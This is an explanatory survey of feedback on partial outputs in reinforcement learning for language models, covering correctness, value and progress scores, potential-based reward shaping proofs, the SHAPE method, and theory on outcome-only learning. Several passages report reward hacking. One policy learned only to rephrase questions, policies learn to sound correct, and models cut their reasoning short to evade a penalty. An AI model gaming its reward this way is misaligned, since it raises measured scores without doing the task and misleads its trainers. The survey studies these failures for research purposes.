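# Judging Unfinished Work: When Feedback on Partial Outputs Misleads AI Training

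## What an overseer judges when work is unfinished

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a large language model, the task might be solving a competition mathematics problem, fixing software or managing someone's calendar. The score usually arrives only when the task is over. By then the model may have written tens of thousands of words, and a single score does not show which of them mattered.

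*ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training agents (models that act through software tools), gives an example. The agent must change a time in a list and switch off two entries, Gym and Work. It reads the list, changes the time and switches off Gym, but leaves Work on. Two of the automatic checks on its work now pass, yet the final reward is zero, the same as for an agent that did nothing. Trainers who see results like this are tempted to reward the completed parts. The *overseer*, meaning whoever or whatever gives the feedback, then has to judge unfinished work, and that judgment can be about several different things.

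### From a score to a change in behaviour

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next step given the *prefix*, which is the task plus everything the model has produced so far. A *rollout* is one sampled completion of a prefix. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the *reward*.

*Outcome feedback* scores only the finished result. If the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a test suite, it is a *verifiable reward*. *Process feedback* scores individual steps or prefixes before any result exists. People or models can supply either kind. An *outcome reward model* learns to score finished answers, and a *process reward model* learns to score each step or prefix.

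*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way a score changes a model's behaviour. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the reward stays at zero until the last token. The trainer then estimates an *advantage* for each token, which is how much better it was than the model's average choice at that point. The update adds up the adjustments that would make each token more probable, each multiplied by that token's advantage, so tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one become less likely. The update therefore depends heavily on how the advantages are estimated. The simplest method takes the final reward, subtracts the average reward over several attempts at the same problem, and gives every token the result.

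In an invented example, a policy must find the sum of the positive solutions of (x² + x)² − 8(x² + x) + 12 = 0. The right answer is 3, which the policy reaches in 30 percent of its attempts. In one attempt, step 1 restates the problem. Step 2 substitutes u for x² + x, which leaves the easy equation u² − 8u + 12 = 0. Step 3 drops the substitution and expands the original equation to x⁴ + 2x³ − 7x² − 8x + 12 = 0. The algebra is valid, but this policy is bad at fourth-degree equations and is unlikely to reach the right answer from there. Step 4 finds the solution x = 1, misses x = 2, and gives 1 as the answer.

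| Point in the solution | Correct so far? | Chance of success from here | Change made by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.30 | – |
| After step 1 (restates the problem) | yes | 0.30 | 0 |
| After step 2 (substitutes u) | yes | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| After step 3 (multiplies out) | yes | 0.10 | −0.65 |
| After step 4 (answers 1) | no | 0 | −0.10 |

Under the simple recipe, the attempt earns 0 against an average of 0.30, so all four steps receive −0.30, including the substitution, which was the one good idea. This is unfair to step 2, but not systematically so. Three-quarters of the attempts that continue from the same prefix will succeed, so over many such attempts the substitution receives +0.45 on average. Outcome feedback eventually credits the good step, but it needs many attempts, and even more on hard problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023)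 points out that most model-written solutions to such problems contain an error, so one more verdict of "wrong" adds little information.

### Correctness, value and progress

An overseer who sees the prefix ending with step 3 can make three judgments. The work is correct so far (*correctness*), it has a one in ten chance of ending well (*value*), and step 3 caused most of the drop in that chance (*progress*). An overseer who has to give the step a single score must choose which of these to report, knowingly or not.

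Value is the expected final reward if a given policy continues from the prefix. With a pass-or-fail reward, that is the probability of passing. Some papers call this "promise", including *AgentPRM* (2025), which applies the idea to agents. Progress is the value after a step minus the value before it, and it equals the advantage when no reward arrives in between. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows why value and progress can favor different steps. In its example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from an already promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a worse one. A search that keeps the highest-value prefixes keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one.

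Progress scores, unlike correctness scores, also cannot add up to more than the final result justifies. The four scores in the table add up to −0.30, which is the final result minus the expectation at the start, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. (Proofs about *potentials*, scores whose differences a trainer adds as extra reward, rely on the same cancellation.) If the overseer instead gave one point per correct step, this failed attempt would get three points, one more than a two-step solution with the right answer.

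The name "process reward model" is ambiguous. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use it for models that score whether a step is correct, and others for models that predict eventual success. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) would reserve the name for models that score correctness and call models that predict success value models.

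Instructions to human labellers also mix judgements of whether a step is correct with judgements of whether it helps reach the solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first "major mistake", meaning either a false statement or a step that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. The multiplied-out equation is neither, because it is true and someone good at algebra could still solve it. Lightman and colleagues had labellers choose between three labels: positive for a sound step that moves towards the solution, neutral for a sound step that doesn't, and negative for the rest. Step 3 would probably be labelled neutral, since they used that label for poor but technically valid suggestions. Yet their best way of scoring whole solutions counted neutral as positive. Early in the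 project, when labellers could steer a solution step by step, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress.

In their data, about 73 percent of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14 percent of the solutions ended correctly. The gap is larger than in ordinary model output because the team deliberately sent its labellers convincing wrong solutions. Still, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a general pattern in which failed solutions often contain many sound steps before the decisive error, and judges trained on such labels are biased towards approval.

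### Value depends on who continues

The value of 0.10 after step 3 depends on this particular policy. A stronger one would try small whole numbers in the fourth-degree equation, find the roots 1, 2, −2 and −3, and succeed almost every time, so multiplying out would barely reduce its chance of success. Setlur and colleagues point out that if the model continuing the work can succeed from any prefix, its value hardly changes, and both good and bad steps show progress near zero. The same is true of a model that fails from every prefix.

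In practice, trainers estimate value either with rollouts or with a *value network*, a second network that learns to predict value alongside the policy. Rollouts are easy to get from a language model because it can continue any prefix. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that the success rate of these rollouts is only a noisy estimate of value. With 16 rollouts from a prefix whose true value is 0.30, the typical error is about 0.11.

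Many teams then simplify further and call a step correct if at least one rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, the number Zhang and colleagues used, a prefix from which each rollout has a 10 percent chance of success would pass this test 57 percent of the time, so the label for step 3 would be close to random.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had two models continue the same 1,000 solutions and labelled each step in this way. The two sets of labels agreed on 79 percent of steps, and agreed less often in longer solutions. Some of the disagreement must be sampling noise, which would appear even if the same model were run twice, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model.

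The value of a partial solution depends on how the model continues from it, as well as on which model continues. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured success rates along real solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning about every thousand tokens and sampled 100 answers at each cut, requiring the model to stop reasoning and answer at once. The resulting success rates give the partial solution's value for a policy that stops there. A policy that keeps reasoning could have a quite different value from the same point.

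In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this dependence as a defect, because whether a step is correct should not vary with the model that continues it. They are right if the judge's job is to find errors. Setlur and colleagues think the purpose of a step score is to raise the rate of correct final answers, so a trivial, repetitive or even incorrect step may deserve credit if it helps the policy reach one.

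### Wrong steps that do no harm

Suppose step 3 had gone differently. The policy keeps the substitution but wrongly factors u² − 8u + 12 as (u − 2)(u − 4). It multiplies the brackets back as a check, gets u² − 6u + 8, and changes the second bracket to (u − 6). If this policy usually catches such slips, the value just after the mistake might fall only from 0.75 to 0.70. An overseer judging value would then mark the prefix down only slightly, even though one judging correctness would reject it.

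Xie and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong step that scores high in rollouts because later work repairs it, and "false negative" for a correct step that scores low because later work fails. These scores are errors only if they were meant to measure the step's correctness. Researchers also differ in how they treat the steps after an error. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling after the error. Yang and colleagues count a later step as wrong if it builds on the error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach.

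Models that reason at length often repair or abandon their errors. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which earlier steps each step relied on in solutions to mathematics and science questions. In three reasoning models, 14.4 percent of the wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6 percent did not contribute to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, and the remaining 6 percent contributed to an answer that was still correct. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did most of the mapping and judged the steps.

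A much smaller study, done by hand, supports the same conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions with a right answer and an error in the reasoning, and found only two in which the error broke the argument for the answer. Models can also reach the right answer without visibly repairing an error. When *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning on grade-school problems, one family of models still answered correctly in 55 to 78 percent of cases with the planted error left uncorrected.

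Errors still matter. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to flag defects in one model's competition solutions, and found 0.17 fatal defects per solution when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight reasoning models, found that further reflection rarely changes a candidate answer once a model has reached one. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues, who found that most checking happens in the middle of the reasoning, about 19 times per solution compared with 6 checks of a final answer. An overseer who judges a prefix just after an error may be judging something the policy is about to fix, but a fix is much less likely just before the final answer.

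### When feedback is misleading

Feedback on unfinished work is *misleading* when training on it moves the policy away from the behavior that feedback on the final result would reward. Feedback can be inaccurate without being misleading. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that process reward models often overestimate the chance of eventual success. If they overestimated it by a uniform 0.10, every value in the table would be wrong, but the progress scores would not change.

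A true judgment, however, can mislead. Step 3 is correct, so rewarding correct steps makes multiplying out more likely, even though this policy fails nine times in ten after multiplying out. Accurate values can mislead too. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy with the values of a strong model, the policy ended up only rephrasing the question, because the strong model could succeed from a rephrased question and so rephrasing scored well. This is *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without doing the task better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of another case, in which the judge rewards steps that look plausible and the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

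The definition uses the final reward as its standard, and that reward can be a poor one. Uesato and colleagues quote a model's solution to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is right. A check of the answer rewards this solution, but a teacher wouldn't. If the purpose is to explain arithmetic to children, the reward is at fault because it ignores the explanation. Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

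Both proofs and experiments can help determine whether a given kind of feedback misleads. A proof can cover every task that meets its assumptions, but those may include exact scores, which no real overseer supplies. Fixed tests measure real judges on existing work, and the results depend a good deal on the test. Zhang and colleagues compared a judge trained on rollout labels with one trained on human labels. In *best-of-N selection*, where the judge picks one of N finished answers without any training taking place, the rollout judge did slightly better (65.9 against 64.9 percent correct, with N at eight). It did far worse at finding the first wrong step, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on a scale that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Neither test shows what happens once a policy starts to learn from the judge and produces prefixes unlike any in the test, some of which score well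 for bad reasons. Finding out requires a training experiment, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately trained no policy against their judges. Such an experiment answers the question for the policy, judge and tasks it uses.

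## Proofs about when intermediate rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

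Researchers call extra rewards of this kind *shaping*. Shaping should speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. One form of shaping has been proven to leave the best behaviour unchanged, however poor the judgments behind the extra rewards. But the proof has conditions that a trainer can easily break without noticing.

### Why riding in circles paid

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a short track with the goal at one end. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the trainer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still loses 1, so moving forward and then back earns 1 in total, and the cyclist can repeat this. If the ride has no time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

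The trainer can fix this by taking the bonus back when the cyclist retreats. The trainer gives each position a score, called its *potential*, say 0, 3, 6 and 9 as the goal gets nearer, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Together they earn −2, the same as before there was any bonus. The bonus doesn't change the total reward for any loop, because the changes in potential around a loop add up to zero.

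A language model given one point per correct step could likewise keep adding correct steps that bring it no closer to an answer. Delta, a fix for exploited step scores, relies on this kind of cancellation, as do several progress rewards for agents.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. Suppose a learner is in a *state* s, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. For a language model, the state is the prefix and the action is the next step. The learner tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, and multiplies each reward by a *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. (With γ = 1, delay makes no difference.) If Φ is the potential, the shaping reward is

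F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, a policy is optimal for the original reward R exactly when it is optimal for R + F. This holds for any function Φ of the state, even a badly chosen one.

Klassen's slides set out the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Q obeys the *Bellman equation*, which says that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next:

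Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the states that might follow, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are R + F, the shaped reward, so the whole line is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Under standard conditions a Bellman equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ gives the value of each action in the shaped task. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same.

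Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may make the best policy worse "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the potential form is the only one that is safe for every possible task, though other forms can be safe in a particular task.

Suppose the trainer on the track gives 0.5 for each forward move and deducts nothing for moving back. If every move carries a penalty of 1, a forward-and-back pair has a net reward of −1.5, so the cyclist does best to head for the goal. If the penalty were only 0.1, the pair would have a net reward of 0.3 and the cyclist would go back and forth forever. A trainer who knows the penalties can use this simpler bonus safely, but otherwise needs the potential form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves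 that harmless rewards outside the potential form exist in every non-trivial environment.

### Why a bad judge does no lasting harm

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that two learners given the same experiences make identical corrections if one receives shaping rewards and the other does not, but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

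To see why, suppose that the second learner's entries currently equal the first learner's plus Φ. The first learner corrects its entry in proportion to an error, the gap between what it has just observed and what it had estimated:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each Φ with the Q-value for the same state gives

r + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ) − ( Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ),

which is the second learner's error. Both entries change by the same amount, so the tables still differ by exactly Φ after the correction, and after every later one. The learners also choose the same actions, because the usual rules for choosing compare the actions within one state, and Φ(s) is the same for all of them.

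The judge's scores are therefore the learner's first guess about which states are good. If the judge is bad, that guess is bad too, but the learner gradually replaces it as it gains experience.

Language models rarely learn from a table of Q-values, but there is a more direct argument that covers them. Add up the shaping rewards over a whole attempt that passes through states s₀ to s_N. The potentials in between cancel, as the intermediate values did in the previous section, and what remains is

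total with shaping = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and every attempt at the same problem shares it.

The algebra example from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose a judge scores every prefix at its true value except the multiplied-out one, which it scores 0.90 instead of 0.10 because it favours long polynomials.

| Step | Payment, accurate judge | Payment, misled judge | This and all later payments, accurate judge | This and all later payments, misled judge |
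|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (restates the problem) | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 (substitutes u) | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 (multiplies out) | −0.65 | +0.15 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 4 (answers 1) | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

The misled judge adds 0.15 for the bad turn and subtracts 0.90 when the wrong answer arrives. If the trainer credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward, known as the *full return*, step 3 gets −0.75 from either judge. The only score left in that total is the 0.75 from before step 3, which step 3 could not affect.

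The misled judge lowers the credit for step 4, and also for every other answer the policy could have given there. The right answer would have received 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 rather than 0.90. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the general case, in which shaping with full returns only subtracts Φ(s) from the credit for whatever the policy does in state s. In reinforcement learning, an amount subtracted this way is called a *baseline*.

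A baseline does not change the average update. Training follows the *policy gradient*, which is the average of each step's credit multiplied by ∇ log π(a | s). Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase what follows it. Subtracting Φ(s) from the credit adds this to the average:

−Φ(s) Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = −Φ(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = −Φ(s) ∇ 1 = 0

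The sums are over all actions, whose probabilities add up to 1 however the model changes, so the extra pushes cancel.

The noise around the average does change. At the start of the algebra problem, where the policy succeeds 30 percent of the time, a baseline of 0.30 gives successes a credit of 0.70 and failures a credit of −0.30, so the average squared credit is 0.21. If a poor judge scores the start 0.95, the credits become 0.05 and −0.95, and the average squared credit triples to 0.63. Larger credits make the updates noisier, so the trainer needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

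By the same argument, an excellent judge can't improve the average update either. With full returns, it can only reduce the noise. To get more from the judge, a trainer has to keep later rewards from fully cancelling its scores. Schulman and colleagues do this with a second discount, λ, which shrinks each later reward further. At λ = 1 the trainer uses full returns, and the judge's errors cancel. At λ = 0 each step receives only its own reward, which is right on average if Φ is the policy's true value and biased otherwise. In the table, λ = 0 would give step 3 a credit of +0.15 from the misled judge, so training would encourage the mistake. With λ = 0.5 its credit would be 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.30, which at least has the right sign.

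### What breaks the guarantee

The most common fault comes from the end term in the formula for the total, γᴺΦ(s_N). This term depends on where the attempt finishes, which the policy partly controls. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. Unless the discount is very steep, a learner trained on the shaped reward prefers the ending that earns nothing.

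Suppose a language model's final check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the trainer adds the judge's scores at weight 2. A fluent wrong answer that the judge scores 0.95 gets 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, while a clumsy right answer scored 0.2 gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, before subtracting the starting potential, which is the same for both. The wrong answer gets more reward even though the trainer rewarded only changes in the judge's score. For this pair, that happens whenever the weight is above about 1.33. A smaller weight can still cause problems, because a policy may increase its total reward by giving up a little accuracy for a lot of fluency.

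Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. On the last step, the trainer then subtracts the preceding prefix's whole score and adds the result of the final check. The two answers' totals are then 0 and 1, as they should be. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't work because it leaves over the potential of the prefix just before the end, which also depends on the policy's choices.

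In Klassen's track, the goal has a potential of 9, but this doesn't change the best behaviour. The track has only one ending and no discount, so the leftover reward is the same for every ride that reaches the goal.

Trainers usually stop a model that reaches a token limit, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero for these cut-off attempts too. If the trainer sets it to zero only for finished answers, then with a weight of 2 on the prefix score, a policy that reaches a prefix scored 0.95 and stalls until the limit keeps a reward of 1.9, while a right answer earns 1.

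*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that the discount in the shaping formula must also match the learner's own. Suppose the trainer computes shaping rewards with γ = 0.9 but the learner simply adds up its rewards. Each intermediate prefix then adds 0.9 times its score on arrival and subtracts the full score on departure, a net loss of a tenth of the score. A right answer that passes through 20 intermediate prefixes, each scored 0.8, loses 1.6 in total, more than the reward for the answer. Guessing at once would earn a higher total reward, even if the guess were wrong. The opposite mismatch, where only the learner discounts, rewards the learner for lingering in highly scored states.

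The judge may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the theorem still holds if the trainer uses the potential each state had when the learner visited it. If a prefix scored 0.8 on arrival and an updated judge now gives it 0.5, the trainer must still subtract 0.8 when the policy moves on. Subtracting 0.5 would leave the policy with an unearned 0.3. For language models, scoring each complete attempt with a single version of the judge avoids the problem. Devlin and Kudenko also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds for such potentials, since the initial table is set before the later changes occur.

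In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential during training from any advice a person gave, and letting it depend on the action as well as the state. They argued that the best policy would stay the same if this potential started at zero, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found an error in the argument. Shaping lowers the value of each action by its current potential, and the initial potential matters only for the very first action. Because the current potential differs between actions, subtracting it can change which action looks best.

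Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. A learner using the 2015 method never settled on the best route. Adding the current potential back before each choice fixed this, but then even good advice made learning slower than no advice. This happened because the potential kept changing, so the amount the learner added back no longer matched what earlier shaping rewards had taken away. Devlin and Kudenko's result is unaffected because their potentials depend on the state and time but not on the action.

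### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not guarantee that shaping speeds up learning, which is the reason for using it. In principle, the best potential is the value of each state under the optimal policy. If later rewards are not discounted, every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every other action earns less, so the learner only has to avoid actions whose average shaped reward is negative.

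Müller and Kudenko tried this ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid where the only ordinary reward was for reaching the far corner. It helped only if the initial Q-values suited it. With all Q-values starting at 0, the learner quickly found good routes, but with all starting at 1 or all at −1, it had not settled on a route after 100,000 training steps. When the values start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. When they start at −1, the first action the learner tries may look better than the rest even if it is poor. Müller and Kudenko recommend shifting the potential to suit the initial values, except at the end of an attempt, where it must stay at zero.

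Wiewiora notes that if a learner's first guesses at the Q-values are too low, the time it needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

Methods that stop a bonus from changing the best behaviour can also cancel its benefit in hard tasks. Forbes and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are so rare that an agent seldom finds any without extra encouragement. A common solution is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but agents can exploit it by seeking out danger for its own sake. The team tried three earlier methods for making such a bonus safe, two of which offset every bonus with a later deduction. None did better than the unmodified bonus, but the team's own method, which adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best, did.

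Developers also stop training long before a language model reaches an optimum, so the effect of shaping during training matters. The formula for the total implies that if the potential is zero at the end, shaping lowers every policy's average reward by the same amount. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. But the ranking does not determine which policies a learner passes through. A Q-learner with a bad judge starts out acting on bad guesses, and if training ends before experience has corrected them, the trained policy still acts on them.

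Finally, the theorem preserves the best behaviour as defined by the final reward, even if that reward comes from a check that accepts a solution containing "there are 2 days in a day" because the final number is right.

### A length penalty that gives up the guarantee

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, apply the theorem's formula to language models that solve mathematics problems, and change it on purpose. They divide each solution into segments, cutting at points where the model was unsure of its next token. At each cut they make the model answer within 16 tokens, several times over, and use the success rate as the potential. Each segment then receives the final result (1 or 0) plus 0.3 times a shaping term:

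γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)

The discount γₖ falls from 1 towards a minimum of 0.9 as the segment gets longer. The shaping term therefore equals the gain in potential minus a penalty of (1 − γₖ)Φ(sₖ₊₁), which is largest for long segments that end in a promising position. After weighting, the penalty is at most 0.03 per segment.

This is a mismatched discount, so the theorem no longer applies. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they don't want to preserve the original best policy, because it is chosen without any penalty for long answers. They instead prove the weaker result that any correct solution earns more total reward than any incorrect one, as long as the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. At their weight of 0.3, a correct solution gets at least 0.7 and an incorrect one at most 0.3.

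That prevents a fluent wrong answer from outscoring a clumsy right one, but it only compares single solutions, while training compares policies. For example, one policy might be right 80 percent of the time with an average penalty of 0.024 per segment, while another is right 79 percent of the time with segments too short to be penalised. If they are otherwise alike, the first averages 0.776 per segment and the second 0.79, so training favours the less accurate policy. Ai and colleagues would presumably accept that trade for shorter answers, but it changes the objective.

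SHAPE also departs from the theorem by not setting the final potential to zero. This may do little damage, because a model asked for its answer right after giving one will probably repeat it, so the last potential would agree with the final check. More importantly, each segment receives only its own shaping term and none of the later ones, as with λ = 0, so the judge's errors don't cancel even without the length penalty. The scores are also biased, because they measure the value for a policy that must stop and answer immediately. A segment that starts a promising new approach would lose credit if it temporarily made the model less able to answer.

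Ai and colleagues compared SHAPE with training on the final result alone and with an earlier method, MRT. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

| Model | Final result only | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
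| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

SHAPE did best throughout, and its answers were 23 to 32 percent shorter than those from final-result training. Giving up the guarantee evidently did not hurt accuracy here and probably helped.

As Ai and colleagues write its formula, MRT uses the potential only as a baseline. A segment receives R + α(R − Φ(sₖ)), where R is the final result, α is a weight and Φ(sₖ) is the score before the segment began. On average, its updates should therefore point the same way as those from the final result alone, and for two of the three models its accuracy was almost the same. But its answers were 14 to 24 percent shorter, which the baseline argument doesn't explain.

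Ai and colleagues suspect that MRT encourages a model to make mistakes on purpose so that it can earn credit for recovering. They saw erratic surges of backward steps late in MRT training. But under this formula, the segment that makes the mistake gets none of the credit for the recovery, so there should be no such incentive on average, and the surges may have another cause.

SHAPE's results depend on keeping the length penalty mild. With a discount of 0.7, a segment that raises the success rate from 5/8 to 7/8 gets a shaping term of 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625, or about −0.01, so the model is penalized for real progress. In ordinary shaping this would not change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko point out that any discount below 1 makes some small improvements look like losses, and the learner's matching discount offsets this in the total. SHAPE has no matching discount, so nothing offsets the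 penalty. When Ai and colleagues lowered the discount's floor from 0.9 to 0.7, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the model was cutting its reasoning short to avoid the penalty instead of solving the problem.

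## Theory of what step feedback adds to feedback on results

Labeling steps takes a lot of work because someone has to read every line, whereas a program can often check a final answer. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that a trainer can learn from recorded attempts with only final scores almost as well as if every step had its own score, provided the attempts cover a wide enough range of possible steps.

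### Recovering step rewards from totals

In this setting, every step has a true reward, and an attempt's total reward is the sum of its step rewards. Process feedback reveals the reward for each step, while outcome feedback reveals only the total. With only outcome feedback, the trainer looks for the step-reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm.

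Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel in the totals. Suppose an agent books a train or a coach to a city and then one of two hotels, and the fitted reward is 0.3 too high for the train and 0.3 too low for each hotel. The totals for train trips are correct. But the records also contain coach trips to the same hotels, and their totals would be 0.3 too low unless the reward for the coach were also 0.3 too high. In that case, the difference between the train and coach rewards would still be correct.

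The proof generalises this. Once the agent is in a given state, what it does next doesn't depend on how it got there, so the errors before and after that state vary independently. They can cancel reliably only if each is nearly constant, and in that case the totals are also nearly correct for a new policy that combines familiar steps in new ways.

The coverage assumption is that the steps the new policy takes also appear often enough in the records. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given state and how often the policy that produced the records took it. Suppose there are ten decisions with two options each, and the records contain random choices. A policy that always picks the same options takes each of its steps twice as often as the random policy did, so C = 2, but its whole sequence of choices is 1,024 times as common as in the records.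 Earlier analyses of learning from totals often depended on the ratio for whole sequences, which doubles with every extra decision.

Jia and colleagues showed that the first ratio is enough. With n recorded attempts of H steps and M candidate reward functions, the error in a policy's estimated average reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√( H³ · C · log(M/δ) / n ).

The number of attempts needed therefore grows as a power of H rather than exponentially, which is what "no harder up to polynomial factors" means. The simplest version needs C to be small for every policy the learner might choose, because training will favor any policy that the fitted rewards overrate. A more cautious algorithm needs coverage only of the best policy.

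*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows how many more attempts are needed when feedback gives only the total reward for an attempt. If an attempt has H steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, getting within ε of the best total takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, a factor of H more than with step rewards. No algorithm can avoid this extra factor. The paper's hard case has only two actions and no randomness in what follows each action, so the extra factor comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number.

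### What the theorem leaves out

The coverage assumption fits language models badly. A model's state is its whole prefix, so two different routes never lead to the same state. After ten decisions, the ratio for the last step is therefore 1,024 again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to direct preference optimization, a way of training language models on comparisons between answers.

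A pass-or-fail check also differs from a sum of points for correct steps. Ren and Xie studied tasks that succeed only if every step does, and proved that a learner may then need about 2ᴴ attempts for a task with H steps, even with good coverage. Suppose a task has 20 decisions with two options each, and the records contain random choices. Coverage is good because every right choice appears in half the records, but only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and the learner can infer almost nothing from the failures. With step labels, it could identify all 20 right choices from a single attempt. This is a worst case, because a trained language model does much better than random guessing and can repair some of its errors. It is most realistic for problems that the model almost never solves.

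Jia and colleagues' main theorem also takes the records as given, whereas most reinforcement learning on language models generates new attempts during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner that collects its own data can succeed with final scores alone if some fixed mixture of data would cover every policy it might try. They also constructed a two-step task in which learning from final scores takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes only about d²/ε². Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because a wrong model may keep the learner away from the attempts that would expose the error.

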